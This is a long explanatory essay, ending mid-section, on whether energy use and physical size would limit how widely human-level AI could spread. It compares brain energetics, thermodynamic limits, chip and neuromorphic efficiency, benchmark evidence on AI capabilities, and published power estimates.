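# Whether energy and size requirements would limit the spread of human-level AI

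## What the question asks and the units it needs

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the weight of an adult human brain as about 1,350 grams and its energy use as about 400 kilocalories a day, or a steady 20 watts. The most capable AI systems of 2026 run in data centres, on racks (tall cabinets) of specialised chips. One current rack, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 of these chips. It weighs nearly two tons, according to the Particle.news summary *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*. The server maker Supermicro has published plans for data centres built around this rack, *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The cooling in these plans can remove 227 kilowatts of heat per rack, which is more than 11,000 brains produce.

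Writers often compare the energy use of the brain with that of AI. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, compares the brain to a light bulb and AI to a vast infrastructure. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, put the brain's consumption at less than a millionth of the largest supercomputer's. Some conclude from this gap that human-level AI must stay rare or cannot run inside a robot. Others reply that electricity is cheap, that large shared machines are efficient, and that a remote computer can control a robot.

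The comparison is uneven, though, because a rack in a data centre handles requests from many users at once, while a brain serves one person. The 227 kilowatts is the power of the whole machine. One worker's worth of output takes some fraction of that, which can't be worked out from the machine's rated power alone.

### Four questions

The spread of an AI system means growth in the number of copies running at once and in the places where they can work. Whether energy and size would limit it depends on four questions:

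1. Can anyone power one such system at all?
2. Does an hour of its work cost less than an hour of a person's?
3. How many copies can run at the same time?
4. Where can a copy sit: in a data centre, on a desk, inside a robot?

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on which limit is measured. Suppose a machine keeps accounts as well as a trained bookkeeper, draws 50 kilowatts, and fills a cabinet weighing 800 kilograms. Powering one machine is easy, since a large supermarket draws more. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $6 an hour. If a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour, the machine is cheaper as long as hardware and upkeep add less than $24. Now suppose the country has one gigawatt to spare, about the output of a large power station. That is enough to run 20,000 machines. If the country employs a million bookkeepers, nearly all of them keep their jobs for now,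 even if the machine is cheaper. The machine also can't run on a desk, because an ordinary wall socket delivers only two or three kilowatts, and it would drain a robot's two-kilowatt-hour battery in under two and a half minutes, though the robot might still work over a radio link. Halving the machine's power would let the country run twice as many, but each would still draw too much for the wall socket or the robot's battery.

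Published arguments tend to address one or two of these and leave the rest. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* claims that such a system would need more energy than civilisation can supply, which concerns whether even one could be powered. The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, discusses how much such systems would cost to run and how many there could be. If computers become as efficient as brains, he calculates, an hour of thinking would take a fraction of a cent of electricity, and capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give each living person a million watts, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a brain-equivalent computer that runs on 20 watts, and nobody has built one.

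### Power, energy and computing

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy used at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils in three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, enough to run a human brain for five hours. The two units are easy to confuse, and the difference matters here because a machine that draws a lot of power but finishes quickly can use less energy than a low-power machine that takes all day.

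Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, puts a German household's electricity use at 3,000 to 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which averages roughly 370 watts. A rack running at the full 227 kilowatts would therefore draw as much power as about 600 households. Adolf also puts an ordinary chatbot answer at about a third of a watt-hour, which is as much energy as a brain uses in a minute.

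The chips in the rack are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each, about as much as a powerful kettle uses. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for 1,152, or 4.3 kilowatts each. Both figures divide the whole site's power allowance among the chips, and the machines may never use the full allowance. The two plans are for the same hardware but differ by about 70 percent, so an estimate of "power per chip" can vary by that much depending on which plan it is based on, without anyone noticing.

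Computing speed is even easier to misread. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format. A Rubin accelerator has a top rating of 50 quadrillion FLOP/s, and a person doing one operation every second would need about 1.6 billion years to match one second of its work. But that rating is for four-bit numbers, which can each take only 16 values. In the 64-bit numbers of scientific computing, the same chip manages 33 trillion FLOP/s, about 1,500 times fewer. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* reports that the supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 quintillion FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. The rack's headline figure of 3.6 quintillion makes it look twice as fast for a hundredth of the power, but in 64-bit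 arithmetic, the normal basis for rating supercomputers, it has about one seven-hundredth of Frontier's speed.

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron acts on the next. The chips must hold them in fast memory, which sets a minimum size for the machine. At four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. One Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs two. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. The largest model in NVIDIA's comparisons has 10 trillion parameters, which would fill about a quarter of the rack's memory.

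Language models take in and produce text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. A person talking at a normal pace produces about 200 tokens a minute.

Training sets the parameters. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes a network that starts with random weights and guesses masked words in a huge body of text. Its weights are adjusted until the guesses match the original words. Agoston's example used over 3 billion words, about 3,000 times as many as a child needs to learn to speak. Training runs have since grown much larger. The one that NVIDIA uses to compare its racks puts 100 trillion tokens through the 10-trillion-parameter model in a month. A person reading day and night would need more than half a million years to read that much text.

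Running a finished model to do work is called inference. For the question of spread, its energy use usually matters more than that of training, because it recurs with every hour that every copy works. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the energy used in training by saying that it takes a lot of energy to train a human too. A human body uses about 100 watts, so twenty years of growing up take about 17.5 megawatt-hours. A training run that occupied a 100-megawatt data centre for a month would use 72,000 megawatt-hours, as much as raising some 4,000 people. Altman's comparison looks poor on that count, but a trained model, unlike a trained person, can be copied. Spread over a million running copies, the training energy comes to 72 kilowatt-hours each, about what a brain uses in five months.

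### Human-level at what?

The energy that human-level AI requires depends on which work "human-level" covers. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person and uses almost no power. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives the example of sorting or summing a list of a thousand items, which takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman points out that the world now does billions of times more arithmetic than human clerks once did, yet this has not produced billions of times their wages, because machines could do only a small share of the other tasks in the economy. A workable definition of human-level AI is therefore a system that does a given range of work as well as a competent person, with the work named each time.

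How much human work AI can do in late 2026 depends heavily on whether a computer can check the result. In mathematics, OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. For software, the evaluation group METR measures a "time horizon", which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

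AI models have done less well at work that calls for judgement. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that their successors and four other models all fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

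The ranking of models also changes with the work. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering, according to the index scores in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. General office work on a computer falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on a test of such work, at roughly 40 minutes a task.

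It is easy to read too much into a working-week horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the human times are those of a skilled newcomer without background knowledge of the project, that the tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that most jobs are messier and involve other people. Most employers also expect work to succeed more than half the time. A tenfold increase in task length does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks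 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

The best systems are already at or well above human level in mathematics with checkable answers and in much self-contained programming. They fall short of a competent employee at the varied work of a small research organisation. None of these tests involves handling physical objects.

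### What each kind of evidence can show

The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must produce, rules out any conventional computer that would fall below it, but it can't be used to work out how much energy a machine above it would use. Since 20 watts and 1,350 grams of brain are enough for human thought, no law of nature forbids a thinking system that small. Sandberg treats the brain only as proof that such a system can exist, because assuming some number of operations per second and working out their energy use "will give you any answer you want". A meter reading is firmer, but it covers one machine doing one kind of work on one date, and it soon goes out of date. NVIDIA, for example, advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from the Vera Rubin rack as from its predecessor. An experiment can isolate a cause, for instance by running the same robot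 with its computer on board and then at a distance, though the result holds firmly only for that robot and that task.

A forecast that extends a trend can be wrong because the trend can change. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, a new model's horizon was roughly 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra already thought the guess was much too low. METR's November results imply a horizon of a working week, which is close to Cotra's 40-hour mark.

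## How the brain uses its energy and how close brains and chips are to physical limits

### Where the 20 watts go

A brain runs almost entirely on glucose, so physiologists calculate its power use from the fuel it takes from the blood. *Metabolic compartmentalization between astroglia and neurons* puts the adult rate at about 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 of oxygen a minute for every 100 grams of brain. Burning a mole of glucose releases 2.8 million joules, so the glucose rate gives 19.6 watts for a brain of 1,350 grams. The oxygen rate gives a lower figure, 16.4 watts, partly because the brain does not burn all the glucose it takes up. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a figure of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for the whole brain, which is almost exactly 20 watts.

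*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers measure where the brain uses glucose. They inject a volunteer with a slightly radioactive molecule similar to glucose. Cells take it in but can't finish breaking it down, so it builds up where glucose use is highest, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects the radiation.

Several writers on AI use 10 watts instead of 20, partly because they count only the energy cells can use. Cells run on ATP, a small molecule that carries energy from glucose to their pumps and other machinery. One glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, the value Sandberg uses, these hold a little under two-thirds of the glucose's energy, or about 13 of the 20 watts. Lower values per ATP bring the figure closer to 10. Levy and Calvert (2020) count still less in *Computation in the human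 cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, which separates computing from sending signals over distance. A later version of their work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computing in the cortex and 3.5 for communication. Figures around 40 watts, the highest in use, don't fit the measurements, because a 40-watt brain would burn about 150 milligrams of glucose a minute, twice the observed rate.

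Most of the usable energy goes to pumping ions. A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, the resting potential, by pumping sodium out and potassium in. A spike is a brief reversal of that voltage that travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon. At a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, the spike releases a chemical transmitter that lets ions into the receiving cell. The pumps then have to move all these ions back. The first detailed budget, which *Synapses* summarises, was for the cortex of rats, and later ones look very different:

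| Share of energy, percent | Early rat budget | Lennie, human cortex | Jamadar and colleagues, grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47 | 13, including synaptic currents | 9 |
| Synaptic currents | 34 | see above | 49 |
| Resting potentials | 13 | 38 | 20 |
| Transmitter recycling and calcium | 6 | under 2 | 12 |
| Other upkeep of the cell | none | about 48 | 11 |

The rat budget overestimated the energy that spikes use. Its figure was extrapolated from the giant axon of the squid, where sodium is still flowing in while potassium flows out, so the two currents partly cancel and the pumps have extra work to do. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25 percent above the theoretical minimum. Lennie's column differs because Lennie started from the fuel supply and calculated how much firing it could support, while the rat budget assumed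 that neurons fire four times a second on average.

The human cortex has enough energy for each neuron to fire, on average, about once every six seconds. The cortex weighs about 475 grams, and its glucose yields 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Drugs that stop the ion pumps cut the tissue's energy use by about half, so pumping must take about 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP a minute. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of that, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for activity. A single spike and the synaptic currents it triggers require 2.2 billion ATP for pumping. Across 19 billion cortical neurons, the remainder is enough for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

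Neurons that are busy with a task fire much faster than this average. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment. Lennie also repeated the calculation with every uncertain value set to lower the energy needed for spikes, and the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second, or about one busy neuron in 53. By the main estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses.

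The brain's power use hardly rises when a person concentrates. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking adds about 5 percent, and *The restless brain* reports that the increase is often smaller. Hard thinking therefore adds about one watt to the 19 the brain uses anyway. Anyone who compares the energy used in an hour of human thought with that used in an hour of machine time has to choose whether to count all 20 watt-hours the brain uses or only the one that thinking adds.

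### The least heat that erasing a bit can produce

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer published the limit now named after him, which is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of memory. Erasing a memory cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. If the cell was equally likely to hold 0 or 1, erasure takes it from two possible states to one. Its entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so erasure lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into them.

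At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²², more than twice as many, because he uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which is the limit at about −137 °C.

The correction makes one of his comparisons more striking. Spread over 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, the ceiling is 8.4 million bit erasures a second per synapse. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the ion currents in a neuron, takes about 1.2 million floating-point operations to simulate one second of one small piece of a cell. If a computer simulated one such piece for every synapse, it could erase only seven bits per operation, while ordinary arithmetic on 32-bit numbers erases about 32. So no conventional computer at body temperature could run that simulation on 20 watts, however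 good its chips. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations for every 1,200 in Hodgkin–Huxley and would fit easily under the ceiling.

One way to try to get round the limit is to cool the computer. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, an erasure takes about a quarter as much energy as at room temperature. On Earth, though, a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would use exactly as much energy as the cooling saves. Another way is reversible computing, in which a machine clears its memory by running its steps backwards instead of erasing anything. The physicist David Wolpert was sceptical of this in an interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. According to the notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), statistical physicists today see reversible computing as a non-starter.

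The figure of 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures is an upper bound, not an estimate of what the brain does. In another interview for Open Philanthropy, Professor Kaplan compared this kind of bound to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. Kaplan still found it useful for arguing against the view that a computer would have to simulate the brain's biophysics in great detail, and the Hodgkin–Huxley calculation above supports this.

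### What counts as one step of thought

Sandberg also estimated how much heat the brain must produce because it loses information. Suppose two copies of a network of model neurons start in almost the same state. Their states drift apart, so an observer who can measure only to a fixed precision gradually loses track of which state the network is in. Each time the range of possible states doubles, the observer loses one bit. For one simple type of model neuron, Monteforte and Wolf calculated a loss of about one bit per neuron per spike. With 100 billion neurons firing once a second, the loss is 10¹¹ bits a second, for which the Landauer limit is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. The brain uses about 70 billion times as much power.

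The brain could perform 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures, the ceiling, if it wasted no energy, but it performs only 10¹¹ if only the pattern of spikes matters. The ratio between these two numbers is the factor of 70 billion.

Lennie's ATP figures explain this large factor. One ATP molecule carries about 34 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and a cortical spike takes 2.4 billion ATP. If the spike is one yes-or-no decision, it uses about 80 billion times the minimum. The gap is much smaller if we count synaptic responses instead of spikes. A spike reaches about 17,500 synapses, roughly half of which respond, and each response takes on the order of 100,000 ATP. At one bit per response, the brain is a little over six powers of ten above the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, has also put the gap at about six powers of ten. Levy and Calvert, using their own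 definition of neural computation, get eight.

Most of the disagreement about the brain's efficiency is about what counts as one step of thinking. None of these counts puts the brain close to Landauer's limit. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely to be close, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), and pointed to cells that use billions of molecules to pass on about five bits. Wolpert leaned somewhat the other way, because an organ that uses so much energy has presumably been under heavy pressure to save it. The two views are compatible, because evolution can optimise a design without approaching physical limits.

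### Cannell's case that the brain is near the practical limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2022) argues that kT ln 2 is the wrong benchmark because a real computer has to be reliable and move bits around. Cannell adds up the energy that this requires.

A switch needs much more energy than kT ln 2 to be reliable. That minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and Cannell writes that a switch using so little energy gives the wrong answer nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong once in a hundred times, and at 1 electronvolt once in 10²⁵. A graphics chip with ten billion transistors switching a billion times a second needs roughly that last error rate, and even then would make an error every couple of weeks.

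Cannell models a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. That gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, which matches real chips well. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring, carrying about 10 bits a second, so its signalling needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. For the synapses, Cannell assumes that each multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength with about eight bits of precision. Doing this with noisy electric charges takes about 100,000 of them per synapse, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the whole brain. Cannell takes the brain to use 10 watts, which would be within a factor of ten or so of the least power a machine of its kind could run on.

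If this is right, machines as energy-efficient as brains will arrive only when conventional chips have almost stopped improving, and they will probably look a lot like brains. Human-level AI could still be common. Cannell thought that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model, with each copy using about a kilowatt and costing a few thousand dollars a year.

The essay started a long argument that exposed problems in its physics. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) objected that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier while it exists, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy afterwards and lose only kT ln 2. DaemonicSigil added that a computer doesn't have to multiply with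 noisy charges. Cannell's method needs about 6,000 electronvolts for an eight-bit multiplication, while the thermodynamic minimum for doing it digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that brains and every computer anyone knows how to build dissipate the full energy of each bit, and that the claim had only ever been about such machines. Cannell added that the 0.32 figure left out the energy a multiplier needs for reliable switches and the wires between them. When a critic objected that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests something much stronger, Cannell agreed to write "limits for conventional computation" in future.

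The wire model fared worst. One contestant calculated the losses in a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. With a one-watt input signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's supposed minimum. Such a cable is over two centimetres thick, so a million kilometres of it could not fit in a skull, but it shows that the minimum isn't a law of physics.

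Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains why the model fits real chips anyway. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal above the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is easy. Since the loss in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, chips waste roughly half a million times more energy in their wires than they have to, and the resulting loss happens to be close to Cannell's number. Byrnes lists possible remedies, such as a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor or microscopic mechanical switches. He believes the physics of at least some of them is sound but does not expect them in commercial chips any time soon.

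Cannell also argued that the brain could not be much smaller because it would overheat. The brain gives off 10 watts through about a hundredth of a square metre, and the formula for radiated heat implies that a brain a tenth as wide would reach some 1,180 kelvin at the same power. But neither brains nor chips lose much heat by radiation. Blood flows through the brain at 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute and carries off 20 watts while warming by about a third of a degree. Liquid cooling similarly removes 227 kilowatts from a Vera Rubin rack, and the surface that releases the heat can be far from the computer. The pumps and radiators add weight, which matters a good deal in a robot but hardly at all in a building.

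Another objection is that chips can run some methods that evolution could never have tried. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and people recognise a scene within a fraction of a second, so the brain has time for perhaps a hundred sequential steps. One commenter imagined a way of processing images that needs far fewer operations in total but a thousand sequential steps. Evolution would have missed it because brains are too slow to run it, but a chip could run it easily. Cannell answered that evolution and engineers searched separately and ended up with similar networks, and that sequential methods lose much of their advantage once the energy for fetching data from memory is included. The similarity is weak evidence, because the engineers knew about brains and so their search was not fully independent.

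Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk supporting Cannell's view but later became "much more skeptical" of it. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) concludes that the wire model is probably invalid but that many of the points about design trade-offs are sensible, which seems about right. In a separate exchange, *So true 8-bit equivalent analog multiplication requires about 100k carriers/switches*, Cannell made the more modest claim that the brain strikes a reasonable balance between speed, size and energy. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish a minimum energy use for future machines.

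### How far silicon can still improve

Chips are also far above Landauer's limit. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* puts the energy for adding two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules, roughly 200,000 times the Landauer minimum (kT ln 2 per bit) for erasing the 32 bits that the addition discards. The practical limits of silicon are much closer. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip uses a few hundred electrons' worth of energy each time a transistor switches, when one electron would be enough in theory, but that the true gap is closer to tenfold once the wires are included. A detailed model by Cavin and colleagues, which Cannell cites, allows even less improvement. In that model, the last generation of such chips could hold 100 times as many transistors as a 2021 chip but would be only about three times as efficient. Running all those transistors at full speed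 would take 10 kilowatts.

Yet the energy per operation has kept falling fast. Sandberg cites Koomey's law, the observed trend that it halves every 1.57 years. NVIDIA's Titan X, a 2015 graphics chip, used 40 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules) per 32-bit operation. A 2026 Rubin accelerator works out to 0.05 picojoules per operation at its top rating, based on the 2.5 kilowatts of site power NVIDIA allows for it. That is an 800-fold drop in eleven years, or a halving every 14 months.

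Much of the drop in energy per operation comes from using less precise numbers, since the newer figure is for four-bit arithmetic. If energy rises in proportion to the number of bits, as it does for moving data, the shorter format accounts for a factor of 8. If it rises with the square of the number of bits, as it roughly does in a multiplier circuit, the format accounts for a factor of 64. The remaining improvement is somewhere between 12 and 100 times, which means energy per operation halved every 1.7 to 3 years. On 64-bit numbers, Rubin uses about six times as much energy per operation as the older Frontier. Four-bit numbers are good enough for running many neural networks, so AI does benefit from the saving, but chipmakers can't repeat it many more times because a number needs at least one bit.

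By one crude measure, a Rubin chip is already about as energy-efficient as the brain. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, which at 20 watts is 0.2 picojoules each. The chip uses 0.1 picojoules for a four-bit multiplication and an addition. This comparison favors the chip, because its top rating applies only when the numbers have already reached the circuits that use them. It may also understate the brain's efficiency, because a synapse may well do more than one four-bit multiplication.

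Fetching those two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Cannell calculates that for a network with as many connections as a brain, reading 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory three centimetres away, a hundred times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain doesn't have to do this, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it. Only the neurons' signals travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of them than connection strengths. Even so, Levy and Calvert calculate that the cortex uses 35 times as much energy on communication as on computing.

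### Chips that copy the brain's layout

In-memory chips store data and do arithmetic in the same place. The analogue version is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs, and the resistors represent the connection strengths. The currents that add up along each column give the result, so the chip multiplies and adds without fetching data. However, Cannell found that the best reported designs get close to the brain's estimated efficiency only at less than four bits of precision, and making the parts smaller makes them noisier.

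Digital designs avoid the noise. IBM's NorthPole chip, which places memory beside its arithmetic circuits, classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process. It achieves this only for networks that fit in its roughly 220 megabytes of memory. A model with a trillion four-bit parameters would need more than 2,000 NorthPoles, and data would have to pass between them.

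Neuromorphic chips go further and also copy the brain's sparse signalling. Their artificial neurons send a signal only when there is something to pass on, so idle ones use little energy. IBM's TrueNorth has a million of these neurons and draws about 70 milliwatts. It performs about 3 billion synaptic operations a second, at 22 picojoules each. Summaries often give the rate as 46 billion, but that is the figure per watt. TrueNorth was efficient for the mid-2010s, when a Titan X GPU needed about 80 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition. But 22 picojoules is about 100 times what a synapse uses, and a Rubin chip now does the equivalent calculation with far less energy than TrueNorth.

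Intel's Loihi chip did better when Chris Eliasmith's group tested it on a practical task, picking out spoken keywords. It used 109 times less power than a graphics chip running the same network and 5 times less than a small processor designed for such jobs. The factor of 5 is more informative, because graphics chips are built to handle many inputs at once and a single audio stream is about the worst case for them. A fivefold saving would be valuable in a battery-powered device, but these tests used small networks, and the savings won't necessarily carry over to a large language model in a data centre.

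### Does thinking depend on its material?

The philosopher Paul Thagard uses facts like these to argue against substrate independence, the idea that thinking is a matter of how information is processed, so that neurons, silicon or anything else with the right organisation could do it. He argues that real information processing depends on energy, that energy depends on the material, and that information processing therefore depends on the material. Thagard admits that this is not a strict proof, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, and he limits the conclusion to important real cases.

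Thagard's first example is the Turing machine, the abstract computer behind much of the theory of computation. It has an endless tape and no power supply, so the fact that two machines can compute the same things doesn't show that both could be built and run. His second is a neural network made of toilet paper, which would be too slow and fragile to be useful. He also doubts the thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with chips one by one, because the chips would be too big, run at the wrong speed and need a different power supply. He compares them to artificial hearts, which surgeons first implanted permanently in 1982 but which still served only as a stopgap decades later.

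Both premises are true, but what follows from them varies with the meaning of "depends". Thagard's definition is that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other. By that standard the material matters, because Loihi and a graphics chip differed 109-fold in power when running the same keyword network. But both chips recognised the same words. Substrate independence is the claim that different materials can do the same processing, which doesn't require them to use the same amount of energy, so a defender of it can accept every energy figure in this section.

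The argument needs a threshold beyond which using more time or energy makes a system unworkable. Thagard's examples are an animal that dies because it recognises predators too slowly and a machine that its owners scrap because it uses more electricity than they can supply. The Hodgkin–Huxley simulation on 20 watts also crosses such a threshold, but this rules out only one very detailed method on one very small power budget. A bigger budget or a simpler model removes the obstacle, and a data centre has millions of times as much power available as the brain.

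A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. It concerns practical medium independence, meaning whether a process can move to another material and still run with the time, space and energy that people can provide. The answer can differ from one task to the next, and only trying will settle it. Silicon already meets this standard for competition mathematics and much programming. The same chips may fail at work that a machine must do inside a moving body on a small battery, and a change of material, such as neuromorphic hardware, could make that work possible. Thagard also doubts whether computers could have emotions or consciousness, but for a separate reason. He suspects that these may depend on the particular chemistry of the body, a question that measuring energy use cannot settle. He does not claim that AI is impossible.

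## Estimates of the power needed to match a brain

### Krauss's 10 terawatts

In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, which was within a factor of two of all the power humanity then used. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, a trillionth as much. The amount of computing done per watt had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency, because a trillionfold improvement requires 40 doublings. Krauss thought it extremely unlikely that efficiency could double 40 times without a change in the way computers compute.

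Krauss did not explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg calculated how much computing it would power. The world's computers used about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation on average. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. On graphics chips, which used roughly a nanojoule per operation, it would power 10²². Most published estimates of the brain's computing are lower, with a median around 10¹⁸. The only one Sandberg found in the same range was Thagard's, from 2002, which allowed that single protein molecules might count as computing elements. If the brain really did 10²² operations a second, a graphics chip of the time would have had about a hundred-billionth of its capacity, yet such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well. Krauss's implied count is high but not absurd, since Sandberg himself had once used 10²² to 10²⁵ to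 be on the safe side.

The hardware assumption is easier to fault, because an average over the world's computers includes many old, inefficient ones. The Titan X used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, so 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would have taken 16 gigawatts in 2015, about 1/600 of Krauss's figure. Rubin accelerators would need 20 megawatts at their four-bit rating.

Krauss's estimate of 120 years also depends on the three-year doubling time. With Koomey's doubling time of 1.57 years, it falls to 63 years. The recent doubling time, adjusted for number formats, is between the two. The bigger problem is that Krauss counted the doublings until a computer draws as little power as a brain, but people can run machines that draw far more. Twenty doublings in efficiency would cut 10 terawatts to 10 megawatts, which is well within a data centre's capacity.

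### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan give a much more explicit calculation in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. One of its simulations, covering 10 million neurons of cortex, drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than real time. Eight hours at that power uses 7.8 billion joules.

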